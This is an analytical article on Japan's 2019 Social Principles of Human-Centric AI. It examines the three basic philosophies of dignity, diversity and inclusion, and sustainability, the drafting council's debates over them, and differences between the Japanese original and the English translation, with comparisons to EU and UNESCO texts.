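# Japan's three basic philosophies for AI: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability

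## What the three philosophies say and what they are for

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (人間中心のAI社会原則, *ningen chūshin no AI shakai gensoku*) are the Japanese government's general statement of how the country should take up artificial intelligence. A council of ministers, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, adopted them on 29 March 2019. Their second chapter, headed "basic philosophies" (基本理念, *kihon rinen*), sets out three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. *Kihon* means "basis", and *rinen* means a guiding idea or ideal. The Cabinet Office issued both the Japanese original (2019) and the official English version.

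The Social Principles carry weight partly because a council of ministers adopted them. The prime minister created the council in July 2018, and its founding decision, the Cabinet Office's *統合イノベーション戦略推進会議の設置について* (2018), makes the Chief Cabinet Secretary its chair and every other minister a member. A separate council of experts drafted the text. Officials moved the expert council under the ministers in February 2019 so that the result would stand as a single government view, according to the minutes of its last meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019). But the principles are not law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy, lists them as active and non-binding in its entry *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025).

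The introduction explains the need for the philosophies by describing problems that endanger humankind as a whole, such as environmental damage, widening inequality and the depletion of resources. It also describes Japan's own problems, including a low birth rate, an ageing population, labour shortages, emptying rural areas and rising public spending. It presents AI as a key technology for dealing with all of these. It also says that AI is likely to have large effects on society, and concludes that Japan should prepare by changing itself, including its schools, companies and public institutions, as well as by improving the technology.

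Society 5.0 is the government's name for the society it wants next, after the hunting, agricultural, industrial and information societies (1.0 to 4.0). According to the Cabinet Office's *Society 5.0* page, a national science plan introduced the term in 2016 to describe a human-centred society that joins cyberspace to physical space to achieve economic growth and solve social problems together. Getting there requires an AI-Ready society (AI-Readyな社会), one that has already made the changes it needs to benefit from AI or can adopt AI at once when a need arises. In such a society, individuals would know enough to use AI at work and at home, companies would build their strategies around it, and data would exist in a form that AI can analyse.

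A footnote in the Social Principles describes Society 5.0 as a sustainable, human-centred society in which diverse people respect one another's diverse forms of happiness and can attain them. This description nearly restates the three philosophies, which are best read as an account of what Society 5.0 is supposed to be like rather than as a separate code of ethics.

### The three values, clause by clause

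The chapter opens with the principle that AI should do more than bring people efficiency and convenience. The drafters want Japan to use it as a public good for humanity (人類の公共財) and to change the character of society, with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as the reference point. In the public consultation on the draft, one commenter objected to the phrase "public good", arguing that economists reserve it for things private firms cannot be expected to supply, whereas private firms do most AI research. The commenter preferred "common asset" (Cabinet Secretariat, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」（案）に関する意見募集に対して提出された意見*, 2019). The drafters kept their wording, presumably because they meant it as an aspiration rather than as an economic term.

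**Dignity** is the first philosophy, stated as "a society that respects human dignity" (人間の尊厳が尊重される社会). Its explanation, one long sentence in Japanese, combines a warning with a hope. The warning is that people may come to depend too heavily on AI, or that someone may use AI to control how people behave. The drafters attribute both outcomes to an excessive pursuit of efficiency and convenience, so the warning applies to well-meant automation as well as malicious use.

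The hope is that people will master AI as a tool (道具として使いこなす, "handle as a tool, with full command"). They would then show more of their abilities, create more, do work they find worth doing, and live well both materially and mentally. The text does not define dignity but describes life in a society that has it, and the person it describes is active, creative and usually employed. It leaves open what dignity means for somebody who cannot work or cannot handle the tool.

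**Diversity and inclusion** means "a society where people with diverse backgrounds can pursue diverse happiness" (多様な背景を持つ人々が多様な幸せを追求できる社会). Diversity here includes values and ways of thinking as well as origin. People are also to pursue different kinds of happiness, which is a stronger idea than giving everyone equal access to the same kind. Society should flexibly include these people (包摂, *hōsetsu*, "to take in and embrace") and create new value by doing so. The drafters call this both an ideal of the present age and a major challenge, and they regard AI as a powerful tool for approaching it.

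Hiroaki Kitano, the drafting council's vice-chair, gave examples of what such a tool might do when he presented a parallel proposal from Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. According to the minutes, they included support for foreign workers, parents at home with small children, older people and people with disabilities. The motive is economic as well as moral, since inclusion is expected to produce something new. The ban on discrimination is not in the philosophy but in the seven principles that follow.

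**Sustainability**, or "a society with sustainability" (持続性ある社会), has the widest scope of the three. Under this philosophy, Japan should use AI to create a steady stream of new businesses and solutions, remove social disparities, and become a society that can cope with climate change and other global environmental problems. The environment comes last in this list, and the paragraph on sustainability covers only what AI might do for it, without mentioning the electricity and materials that AI consumes.

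This is also the only philosophy that specifies who has a duty. Under it, Japan, as a nation built on science and technology, has a duty (責務, *sekimu*) to strengthen its accumulated knowledge with AI and so help build such a society. Shinichi Urakawa, an insurance executive on the drafting council, took "accumulated" to refer to know-how that Japanese industry has built up but not yet digitised.

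All three headings end in the word *shakai*, "society", and each philosophy describes a kind of society to aim for. None is a property of an AI system, such as accuracy or explainability, so an engineer cannot test a product for it. Nor can a person assert any of them as a right against a company or a ministry.

In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the lawyer Hiroki Habuka interprets the goal as realising the three philosophies through AI, not restricting AI to protect them. Habuka compares this with the OECD's AI principles, which begin with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being as goals to achieve through AI. This interpretation fits diversity and sustainability, whose paragraphs are entirely about what AI can help bring about. It fits dignity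 less well, because half of the sentence on dignity describes a society Japan should not build, and it is hard to avoid building that society without declining some uses of AI.

### From philosophies to principles

The Social Principles have four layers, with the philosophies at the top. The second layer is the vision of the AI-Ready society, which the drafters divide into five aspects: people, social systems, industrial structure, innovation systems and governance. The third layer contains seven principles for society as a whole, and especially for lawmakers and public administration. The fourth contains principles for the research, development and use of AI, which developers and businesses are to write for themselves.

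During the government's consultation, Intel said the draft should explain why the basic philosophies matter to an AI-Ready society, and proposed a new chapter title to make the connection. The title did not change, but the connection appears in chapter 4. The Japanese text there presents the principles as necessary for realising "a society that has the three basic philosophies", which makes the principles a means of achieving the philosophies.

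No table in the document matches philosophies to principles. The right-hand column below is an inference from shared wording and subject matter.

| Principle | Main content | Philosophy it carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centric | AI must not infringe fundamental human rights; people decide how to use it | Dignity; diversity and inclusion |
| 2. Education and literacy | Everyone gets an equal chance to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science | Diversity and inclusion; sustainability |
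| 3. Privacy protection | Uses of personal data must not infringe freedom, dignity or equality | Dignity |
| 4. Ensuring security | Society balances benefits against risks and does not rely on one AI or a few | Sustainability |
| 5. Fair competition | No country or company may exploit a dominant position to collect data unfairly | Sustainability |
| 6. Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjust discrimination; explanations that suit the situation | Dignity; diversity and inclusion |
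| 7. Innovation | Cooperation across borders, sectors and social groups; regulatory reform | Diversity and inclusion; sustainability |

Dignity is the easiest of the three philosophies to trace into the principles. Its warning reappears in the human-centric principle, which calls for education and other measures to keep people from depending too much on AI or using it to manipulate other people's decisions. The word "dignity" appears again in the privacy principle and in the sixth principle, which rules out treatment that is unjust in the light of human dignity. By that point, a hope about society has become something close to a prohibition on treating individuals in certain ways.

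On diversity, the human-centric principle repeats the phrase about diverse people pursuing diverse happiness almost word for word. The sixth principle adds the missing ban on discrimination, listing race, gender, nationality, age, political beliefs and religion. The innovation principle is more businesslike and calls for research to draw on people from across those same divides.

The seven principles cover only part of the sustainability philosophy. The fair competition principle covers its economic side and is meant to sustain growth and keep wealth and influence from concentrating unfairly in a few hands. The education principle also addresses disparities. In the security principle, "sustainability" instead means that society should keep working when an AI fails. In the Cabinet Office's draft replies to the consultation, *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019), officials cited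 resilience against attacks and accidents as a reason Japan should not depend on a few AI systems. None of the seven principles in chapter 4 mentions climate or the natural environment, although the philosophies include them.

The fourth layer is two short paragraphs long. Developers and operators should draw up and follow their own principles, based on the philosophies and the seven principles, while Japan works for a non-binding international consensus. In 2024, two ministries offered businesses a ready-made list of ten principles. The drafters declined to define AI narrowly and applied the text to "highly complex information systems in general", although the banking association, Fujitsu and others objected that this was too vague.

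### An invented case: the short-staffed care home

This invented case combines two problems from the document's introduction, ageing and the shortage of workers. A care home in a shrinking town has 60 residents and cannot fill its night shifts. The manager installs ceiling cameras and bed sensors, with software that alerts staff when a resident falls, leaves the bed or sleeps unusually badly. Two carers now cover a night that used to need four. One resident, Mrs Mori, is 84, steady on her feet, and has made herself tea at three in the morning for most of her life. Now every trip to the kitchen sets off an alert, and a carer walks her back to bed.

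Sustainability is the best argument for buying the system. Without the system, the home might have to close, and the residents of a rural town would lose a service that people in cities still have. The maker also gains a product it can sell to other homes, which is the kind of new business the drafters hoped for.

Dignity gives reasons both for and against the system. Carers who no longer patrol the corridors could spend that time talking with residents, which is closer to the rewarding work the text describes. Residents might also have more freedom if staff felt able to let them wander at night, knowing that any fall would trigger an alert. But the two carers who have given up their rounds now depend completely on the alerts, and Mrs Mori's nights now conform to the software's definition of a normal night. Nobody set out to control her behaviour, but the pursuit of efficiency led to it,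 as the text warns can happen.

Her tea is also a small example of diverse happiness. The man in the next room instead wants the camera, because he is afraid of lying on the floor until morning. Diversity and inclusion would suggest fitting the system to each person, such as by removing one resident's camera and making another's alarm quieter, but every exception takes staff time. If half the residents refuse the cameras, the manager needs a third carer at night, cannot find one, and has to close some beds, so the home cannot fully uphold all three values.

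The seven principles narrow the manager's options. They rule out hidden cameras, because people should be told when AI is in use and how it obtains its data. Medical history is among the most sensitive personal data, and residents should have a real part in managing what the home holds about them. There should be occasions for open discussion of the system, and its makers, sellers and users should share responsibility for what it does. The principles don't specify whether two carers are enough, or whether a carer must confirm an alert before anyone acts on it. Officials had drafted a clause on designing systems so that a human can step in and judge, but the drafting council removed it, partly because human intervention can make the results worse when the AI is more reliable than the person.

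The Social Principles do not rank the three philosophies or provide a rule for conflicts between them. The philosophies are numbered, but the text does not explain what the numbers mean. It does not call the philosophies equal either, although it does call the five aspects of the AI-Ready society equal, in a sentence the drafters added after Intel asked for it. The closest thing to a priority rule is the opening line of the human-centric principle, which says that no use of AI may infringe the human rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards. Mrs Mori's dignity should therefore prevail where it is also a constitutional right, but where it is a matter of tea at three in the morning, it is weighed against other considerations.

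The drafters usually try to balance values. They want society to weigh the use of personal data against its protection in light of cultural background and common understanding, and a system of governance that takes account of people who find it hard to make themselves heard. There is a fair case for this approach, because AI is defined so broadly that the same text has to cover both bed sensors and share trading, and any fixed order of values would be wrong for some uses.

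One objection is that loose agreement can hide a lot. James Wright, who interviewed three members of the committees behind Japan's AI ethics principles for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, argues that the progressive values in such documents conceal a "deeply conservative approach" that reproduces existing inequalities. Wright is criticizing how the government handles AI ethics as a whole, and a made-up care home cannot prove him right, but it does show where the risk would lie. Because the values are not ranked, whoever runs the home decides how to weigh them, and may do so without asking Mrs Mori.

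## How the council arrived at three

Dignity, the first of the three philosophies, was the last to be added. In October 2018 the officials preparing the text had a list of five values that did not include it. A lawyer on the drafting council asked for dignity to be included at that month's meeting. By November the officials had cut the five values to three and put dignity at the top.

The council first met on 8 May 2018. Its chair, Osamu Sudo, was a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo. Kitano, the vice-chair, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and also led Keidanren's task force on AI principles, so the business federation could influence the government's thinking directly. The attendance lists for the four meetings from September to December include 25 members. Eleven held posts at companies such as Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and Yahoo, and ten came from universities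 and research institutes. The other four were a lawyer, a doctor from the Japan Medical Association, the head of a deep-learning association and the office head of a group concerned with technology for older people. Cabinet Office officials served as the secretariat and wrote the drafts until November, when members took over much of the writing.

### Happiness and its five elements

At the 5 September meeting, the officials' outline had "Happiness" at the top, in English, with "well-being" as a possible alternative. Its five axes, also in English, were diversity, productivity, creativity, sustainability and safety. One member had suggested in writing that Japan might aim for "happiness without victory" (勝利なき幸福, *shōri naki kōfuku*), meaning that it would earn and share out enough wealth for people to live well even if it did not dominate the world AI market.

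Several members distrusted happiness as a goal, according to the minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office. Hiroshi Maruyama of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, asked whether the country wanted happiness at the expense of human rights. An algorithm told to maximise happiness could easily leave people content but unfree, as in the film *The Matrix*. Kitano agreed that such a life would be unbearable. He thought the draft's phrase about diverse people pursuing diverse happiness already implied rights and freedom, since nobody could pursue anything without them, but he was willing to make this explicit.

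Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, argued that people also have a right to be unhappy. He thought the public feared AI because it might threaten their power to decide for themselves, their way of life and their safety, and he considered the power to decide the most important. He cited the European Union's data protection law as an example of protection, because it lets people refuse to be bound by fully automated decisions. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, preferred a broader word, *shutaisei* (主体性, "being the subject", roughly "agency"), and wanted to pair it with diversity. The worry behind the later paragraph on dignity, that AI might end up making people's choices for them, came up that day, though nobody used the word "dignity".

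Arisa Ema, also of the University of Tokyo, objected that the outline described the AI-Ready society before the desirable society. Ema asked what society was supposed to be ready for, and wanted the purpose to come first. The next outline put the basic philosophies ahead of the AI-Ready society, and that order has remained.

The council received that outline on 2 October. It summed up the philosophy in one sentence about achieving a lasting society in which people with diverse backgrounds, values and ways of thinking pursue diverse forms of happiness. Below that sentence, it listed the same five words as in September, now with explanations. The officials asked whether anything important was missing.

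Kitano replied that the five elements should not all be on the same level. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, he believed they came from an interim Keidanren report, and Keidanren's members now saw diversity and sustainability as the two main sources of value. He explained that creativity grows out of diversity and that a society without safety cannot last. The government's new AI strategy, which Kitano had helped write, already had a headline about embracing diversity and achieving sustainable development. Haruo Takeda of Hitachi complained that the headline included only two of the council's five elements. Kitano answered that "human-centric" was too broad a term to mean much until somebody broke it down.

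Two of the final three philosophies therefore had strong support from outside the council. The third, dignity, came from Fukuoka, who spoke soon after Kitano and politely disagreed with him. Fukuoka argued that the document called itself human-centric, that the preamble to the United Nations Charter invokes human dignity, and that Europeans seemed to him to care about it a great deal. He also thought AI gave people a kind of dread about what would become of them as human beings, and that the text should address that.

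Some also had doubts about diversity, though nobody wanted to remove it. Shinichi Urakawa, the insurance executive, supported it but warned that readers would not see what it had to do with AI. He saw the connection as industrial, since shared AI platforms could join up the many specialised technologies scattered around Japan. Ema pointed out that people with different values will come into conflict, and asked for some account of how they would talk to one another. The philosophies do not provide one, and the closest the adopted text comes is the call for open discussion in the sixth principle.

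Takehiro Ohya, a law professor at Keio University, distinguished three senses of "happiness": pleasure, well-being and self-realisation. He observed that the last two often conflict, as when a scholar gives up sleep to finish a paper. He advised keeping the word but explaining that it meant a life of one's own above some guaranteed level of well-being. The adopted chapter uses the word without that explanation.

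### Five become three

On 6 November Takao Nitta, one of the officials, introduced three values under the English labels Dignity, Diversity & Inclusion, and Sustainability. He said members had suggested adding dignity, a frequent subject at the UN, and that the secretariat had consolidated the list. Diplomatic considerations may also have favored dignity. Earlier in the same meeting Nitta had reported that the EU's forthcoming guidelines would cover it, and another official had urged the council to keep in step with Europe.

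According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Nitta also suggested how the three fit together. Dignity concerns the individual people who make up society. Diversity and inclusion concern the society in which those people live together and pursue different kinds of happiness. Sustainability adds time, since such a society has to last.

The scheme explains why there are three philosophies and why they come in this order, but it fits the paragraphs only loosely. Pursuing one's own happiness is as much an individual matter as dignity. The sustainability paragraph also covers inequality between people alive now, which has no special connection with time. Nitta called the scheme a way of sorting out one's thoughts, and the adopted text does not contain it.

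The elements that lost their place at the top did not all vanish. The table follows each of the five from October onwards.

| Element in October | What the officials meant by it | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | People of any sex, nationality, age, ability or income can succeed with AI and enjoy its convenience | The second philosophy, with inclusion added |
| Productivity | People use AI to do highly productive work | The "people" aspect of the AI-Ready society |
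| Creativity | Talented people with dreams and ideas start new businesses and industries | The dignity paragraph and the AI-Ready society |
| Sustainability | AI helps solve Japan's problems and the world's | The third philosophy |
| Safety | Everyone can supply and use data without worry | Mainly the security principle |

Creativity changed most as the council settled on the three philosophies. Hinae Niori, who runs a company called manma, objected in October that the phrase about talented people seemed to dismiss everybody else. The final dignity paragraph says AI should help people in general to show creativity. The council dropped productivity from the philosophies, and the dignity paragraph refers instead to work worth doing.

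Fukuoka noticed in November that the draft had a security principle, which dealt with attacks on systems, but did not mention safety. He thought security was one part of safety. Sudo agreed, and the December draft of the security principle weighed gains in safety against security risks.

Members mostly praised the new chapter and asked for only small changes. Kazuto Ataka, chief strategy officer at Yahoo Japan, wanted a few words about creating value from diversity as well as absorbing it. Maruyama noticed that "inclusion" appeared in the heading of the second philosophy but not in the paragraph beneath. The adopted text addresses both points with a clause about flexibly including diverse people and creating new value. The economic motive in that paragraph comes partly from Ataka's request.

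Urakawa asked how the three values led to the five aspects of the AI-Ready society and then to the principles, and proposed a diagram. He suggested, for example, that diversity might be achieved through the innovation system. The adopted document has no such diagram.

Under the heading of dignity, Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN mentioned that some people in Europe were suggesting that AI systems should have certain rights, partly to settle questions such as who holds the copyright in their output. Kitano replied that an AI system presumably has an owner, which complicates the idea. Nakagawa said he was only reporting a trend, but he returned to it when the council discussed who should answer for accidents involving self-driving cars. Ohya then explained that the law could make an AI system a legal person, as it does a company, but that this would achieve little unless the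 system also had property from which to pay damages. Otherwise, people would have to remain responsible. The adopted dignity paragraph concerns only human dignity, and AI appears in it as a tool.

Two larger proposals about sustainability also failed. One came from Noriko Kondo, from the group concerned with technology for older people, who asked whether the paragraph could include a peaceful society without war. Ataka thought a statement on attack would only constrain Japan, since others would go ahead regardless. Kondo called this a very male way of thinking. Sudo left the question open, and Kitano argued that agreement would be easier if the principles avoided military matters, which had their own forums.

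Ataka had been reading *Collapse*, Jared Diamond's book on the fall of societies such as the Maya and Easter Island, and concluded that people often destroy themselves while meaning well. He proposed that the text present AI as a way to avoid that fate, and that the human-centric principle extend to future generations, even those living three centuries from now. Sudo liked the idea of AI as a tool for seeing past the limits of human reasoning. But nothing about distant generations was added to the human-centric principle, and sustainability in the philosophies still concerned present problems.

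### The wording of 13 December

On 27 November the newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* reported on its front page that the principles would centre on making companies accountable for their AI, and mentioned legislation. Sudo opened the council's next meeting, on 13 December, by denying any such plan. Later Yutaka Hatori, the doctor on the council, asked whether the text was more like a constitution, a law or a guideline, and whether anyone could be punished for breaking it. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Sudo answered that it was basically a set of ideals, without a constitution's binding force, and that others should write guidelines reflecting it. Nitta agreed.

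This answer helps explain how the members treated chapter 2. That day they argued at length about the principles on privacy and accountability, because companies might read those as duties. Their comments on the philosophies mainly concerned tone and clarity.

Kitano wanted the dignity paragraph to open more positively. The draft began with people depending on AI, and he felt that readers would take away a sense of danger first. He proposed starting with the idea that AI can increase human dignity, then adding that it may not always do so. Nakagawa suggested swapping the two halves. The adopted sentence still begins with the warning, but the paragraph includes a smaller change that Nakagawa proposed. He argued that people cannot entirely avoid depending on AI, so the text should object only to depending on it "excessively" (過度に, *kado ni*).

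Almost any useful system, including a navigation app, would fail the standard set by the earlier wording. Adding "excessively" made the warning one that a society could follow, though the drafters did not say how much dependence is too much.

Two members proposed other meanings for sustainability. Urakawa wanted it to cover society's ability to keep up as AI improves and spreads to new kinds of data and new uses. Maruyama wanted it to cover society's ability to keep functioning when the information systems it relies on break down. Neither idea is in the adopted philosophy. Urakawa's fits the chapter on the AI-Ready society, where the draft already called for social systems that adapt as AI develops. Maruyama's is close to the meaning of "sustainability" in the security principle. He had said that it didn't need to go in chapter 2 as long as it was included somewhere.

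Other requests concerned the chapter's opening. Kitano asked the drafters to move the phrase about AI as a public good for humanity from the sustainability paragraph to the opening, because it applied to all three values, and they did. Niori noticed that the opening mentioned happiness and a lasting society but had nothing corresponding to dignity, which had been added late. The adopted opening presents all three equally as values to respect and pursue. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, worried that a phrase about the society to be achieved "by using AI" made AI researchers sound arrogant, as if no other technology counted. Fukuoka pointed out that people abroad would not know what Society 5.0 was, and the adopted document explains it in a footnote.

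### Consultation and the adopted text

Sudo, Kitano and the officials revised the draft after the meeting, and the government published it on 27 December 2018. Eighteen submissions arrived in January and February 2019. Chapter 2 stayed the same despite the objection to "public good" and Intel's request for a new chapter title. The council, by then under the ministers who were also responsible for the AI strategy, met on 28 February, and the ministers adopted the text on 29 March.

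The table compares the adopted chapter with the draft as Nitta summarised it to the council on 13 December.

| Part of chapter 2 | Draft of 13 December | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | AI supports the happiness of diverse people and helps build a lasting, better society | AI is a public good for humanity; society should respect and pursue three values |
| Dignity: the warning | People depend on AI, or AI dominates them | People depend excessively on AI, or somebody uses AI to control their behaviour |
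| Dignity: the hope | People master AI as a convenient tool | People master AI as a tool |
| Diversity and inclusion | Society flexibly includes diverse people and creates new value | The same |
| Sustainability: order | Climate change, inequality, damage to ecosystems and strained resources, then new businesses | New businesses, then inequality, then the environment and climate |
| Sustainability: the risk | Using AI may widen gaps between regions and between incomes | No such warning |

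Members had asked for some of these changes on 13 December, including "excessively" and the new place for "public good". That day's minutes contain no request for others, such as the shift from AI dominating people to somebody using AI to control them. The warning is now about whoever operates the AI rather than the AI itself, which suits a paragraph that treats AI as a tool. This also makes the warning relevant to existing technology, since an employer or a government can steer people's behaviour with ordinary software.

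The change to sustainability is harder to defend. In December, Tagui Ichikawa, standing in for a member from a national research institute, had criticised the draft's use of "disruptive innovation" (破壊的イノベーション, *hakaiteki inobēshon*). He explained that the term refers to new kinds of business, not damage to society. He asked the drafters to state carefully that AI creates businesses but can also widen income gaps, which society then has to deal with. Sudo promised to change the wording. The adopted paragraph omits both the term and the warning about inequality. It keeps the hope that AI will remove social disparities but does not mention that AI might cause them.

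## How the Japanese wording compares with English and Western ethics terms

In the Japanese original, the headings of the three philosophies include the English terms "Dignity", "Diversity & Inclusion" and "Sustainability" in brackets beside the Japanese phrases. The official English translation by Japan's Cabinet Office mostly matches the paragraphs under these headings, but it changes the meaning in several places.

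| Japanese | Closer rendering | Official English | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 基本理念 (*kihon rinen*) | Basic guiding ideals | "Basic Philosophy", "values", "basic principles" | One layer of the document has three names |
| 使いこなす (*tsukaikonasu*) | Use with full command | "using" | The skill disappears |
| やりがいのある (*yarigai no aru*) | Worth doing, rewarding | "challenging" | Reward becomes difficulty |
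| 物質的 (*busshitsuteki*) | Materially | "physically" | Living standards become bodily health |
| 多様な幸せ (*tayō na shiawase*) | Diverse kinds of happiness | "their own well-being" | The variety is less visible |
| 一つの有力な道具となりえる | Can become one effective tool | "powerful enough" | A possibility becomes an ability |
| 公共財として (*kōkyōzai to shite*) | As a public good | "for the public good" | AI serves the good instead of being it |

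The Japanese text distinguishes a *rinen*, an ideal to move towards, from a *gensoku* (原則), a principle to follow. It also calls the three philosophies "values" (価値, *kachi*), so "values" is a fair translation. "Basic principles" is more confusing because chapter 4 of the English text uses it for both the principles that follow and the three ideals of chapter 2, so a reader could easily think that all ten items are of the same kind. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, from an Australian state body, more clearly describes seven principles based on three "core societal values".

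The Japanese and English versions of the paragraph on dignity differ more in grammar than in vocabulary. The Japanese puts ability, creativity, rewarding work and a good life into one clause describing a society that respects human dignity. The English uses "and" to join two societies, one that respects dignity and one in which people use AI to get more out of life. The English therefore leaves dignity unexplained, whereas in the Japanese a good life is part of what a dignified society is like.

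*Tsukaikonasu* also matters to the argument of that paragraph, because someone who depends on AI for every decision is using it but has not mastered it. The Japanese wording therefore contrasts dependence with mastery, and the English loses much of that contrast.

On diversity, the translators chose one of the three senses of "happiness" that Ohya had distinguished at the drafting council. In the English, people pursue their own well-being, which they could do while agreeing on what it consists of. The Japanese phrase, "diverse kinds of happiness", suggests that they may not agree. The Japanese also describes a society that creates new value *after* taking in these differences (包摂した上で, *hōsetsu shita ue de*). In the English, inclusion is closer to a method, because society creates value *by* embracing people.

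Several smaller changes, which may be accidental, make the English more confident about AI. In the Japanese introduction, AI helps find solutions to the world's problems, but in the English it helps to "rescue society" from them. Japan is the first country to *face* the problems of a mature society in the Japanese version, and the first to *tackle* them in the English. The hope in Chapter 2 is that AI will lead towards global sustainability, but the English uses "ensure" instead of "lead towards".

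The English departs further from the Japanese in Chapter 3. The Japanese version is a call for the country to think about what its people, institutions and industries should be like to answer the question "What are we using AI for?" In the English version, Japan is instead "advancing technological developments" in those areas.

The English translation also undoes a correction the drafting council made to a sentence about inclusion. The December draft called for listening to diverse stakeholders and also to people who find it hard to speak up. One commenter objected that such people are stakeholders, and members agreed at the February meeting, according to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office. The adopted Japanese text counts them among the stakeholders, but the English mentions them "in addition" to the stakeholders.

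### AI as a public good

The Japanese opening of chapter 2 refers to using AI "as a public good of humankind" (人類の公共財として). The draft of 13 December 2018 glossed the phrase in English as "AI for Social Good". When Kitano asked to move the phrase to the opening, he also said that the English should be "AI as", not "AI for", according to minutes from Japan's Cabinet Office.

"AI for social good" usually describes projects that apply AI to a worthy purpose, such as predicting floods, regardless of who owns the AI. "AI as a social good" means that people share the AI itself.

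Kitano used the phrase again in February, in the plural, while presenting Keidanren's strategy. He argued that if a discussion of AI began with problems such as privacy, people would only say that Japan should give it up. He said companies with the technology had a responsibility to use it as fully as they could for society and humankind. He was therefore using "public good" to argue for adopting AI widely, and he did not propose that anyone give up ownership of it.

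The member of the public who preferred "common asset" (共通資産, *kyōtsū shisan*) had the economic definition of a public good in mind, according to the submissions published by Japan's Cabinet Office. Such a good is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (the supplier can't keep out people who don't pay). Street lighting is a standard example.

The objection is right for commercial services, because a company can close an account and its computers can serve only so many people at once. The objection is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because copying the model leaves the original intact and its developer can hardly stop people from using it. Users still need computers to run it.

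Members did not discuss the objection at their last meeting, and they kept the wording of the consultation draft from Japan's Cabinet Office. The English version avoids the problem by calling for AI to be used "for the public good of humanity as a whole", where "public good" means everyone's benefit. This is closer to the gloss Kitano had rejected, and it loses the suggestion that AI should in some sense be common property. That suggestion fits other parts of the document, such as the innovation principle, which calls for researchers to share computing resources and for nobody to monopolise data.

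### Dignity

The European Union's expert group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019, ten days after Japan's ministers adopted the Social Principles. The European guidelines base dignity on the "intrinsic worth" of every human being, which neither other people nor new technologies may diminish. They require treating people as moral subjects, not as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated".

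Intrinsic worth does not depend on what a person does, so it covers people who cannot work or use AI, whose status the Japanese paragraph leaves in doubt. The Japanese paragraph better explains what a good society would provide, but it gives less protection to people who will never live that way. The two texts are most alike in their warnings, since controlling people's behaviour with AI is also a way of treating them as objects.

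Japan's communications ministry published a table comparing the Social Principles with the EU guidelines and several others. The ministry put the philosophy of dignity under "human-centred", quoting only the hopeful half of the paragraph, and used the human-centric principle in the row for human dignity. For the EU, it filled both rows with a passage on autonomy, which says people must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves" and calls for human oversight of AI in work processes. The ministry evidently considered dignity, autonomy and human-centredness closely related.

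Article 13 of the Japanese constitution requires respect for all the people "as individuals" (個人として, *kojin to shite*) and protects their right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, within the limits of the public welfare. Article 24 requires laws on marriage and the family to be based on the dignity of the individual (個人の尊厳, *kojin no songen*) and the equality of the sexes.

The philosophy instead uses the term *human* dignity (人間の尊厳, *ningen no songen*), as does the fairness principle. The Japanese text of the UN Charter also uses this term, and Fukuoka had cited the Charter's preamble when he asked for dignity. Only the privacy principle refers to the dignity of the individual. That wording makes it easier to ask what a particular system has done to a particular person, whereas "human dignity" suits a worry about what AI may do to people in general.

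Article 13 is closer to the second philosophy, on pursuing happiness. The constitution uses the formal word *kōfuku* and the philosophy uses the everyday word *shiawase*, but both combine happiness with the verb "pursue". An English reader who sees only "well-being" would probably miss the resemblance. The similar wording does not prove that the drafters borrowed the phrase.

The drafting council discussed the constitution in connection with the human-centric principle. The December draft forbade uses of AI that infringe the rights in "the constitution of Japan". Kitano feared that this would be too narrow if ideas about human rights expanded. Ohya suggested "the constitution and international norms", so that Japanese readers would think of their own constitution and Canadians of theirs. International agreements would cover rights that the Japanese constitution does not list, such as privacy.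 Fukuoka preferred to leave constitutions out, because a bad one might deny freedom of religion.

The adopted Japanese text follows Ohya's version and does not name a country. The English text, however, refers to "the Constitution" with a capital C, which again sounds like one particular constitution.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its member states adopted in 2021, is closer to the European view. It links dignity to the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual. The OECD's 2019 AI principles, revised in 2024, list dignity among the values to respect, alongside freedom, autonomy and equality, but do not define it.

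### Inclusion and non-discrimination

Taking people in (*hōsetsu*) does not by itself rule out treating them worse than others, so the fairness principle's ban on discrimination matters. That ban would not be enough to include everyone, because a booking system that treats all its users identically may still be useless to someone who cannot see the screen.

The EU guidelines combine diversity and fairness in one requirement, "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", which covers equal treatment, equal access through inclusive design, and the involvement of everyone affected. The communications ministry's table lists this requirement in both the diversity row and the fairness row, but the Japanese entries in those rows differ. The ministry matched diversity with the second philosophy and with passages on access and education, and put the ban on discrimination only in the fairness row.

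An exchange about speech recognition on 13 December shows where the separation has consequences. The draft fairness principle required the data behind AI to be as complete and fair as possible. Yutaka Kidawara, from a national communications research institute, said his colleagues' speech recognition could not handle every dialect and that its accuracy varied with the speaker's age. He asked whether adding one dialect would oblige them, under the principle, to add them all. He suggested judging fairness in light of what a system's designers had set out to do. Urakawa added that companies almost never have complete data, for instance because some employees will not wear the sensors they are given.

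The adopted fairness principle requires fair treatment "under the design concept of AI" (AIの設計思想の下において). This is a reasonable concession to engineers, who cannot build for everybody at once. But a service designed around standard Japanese could satisfy the principle while failing elderly dialect speakers in the countryside. That would be a shortcoming only under the philosophy of inclusion, which creates no duty for the company.

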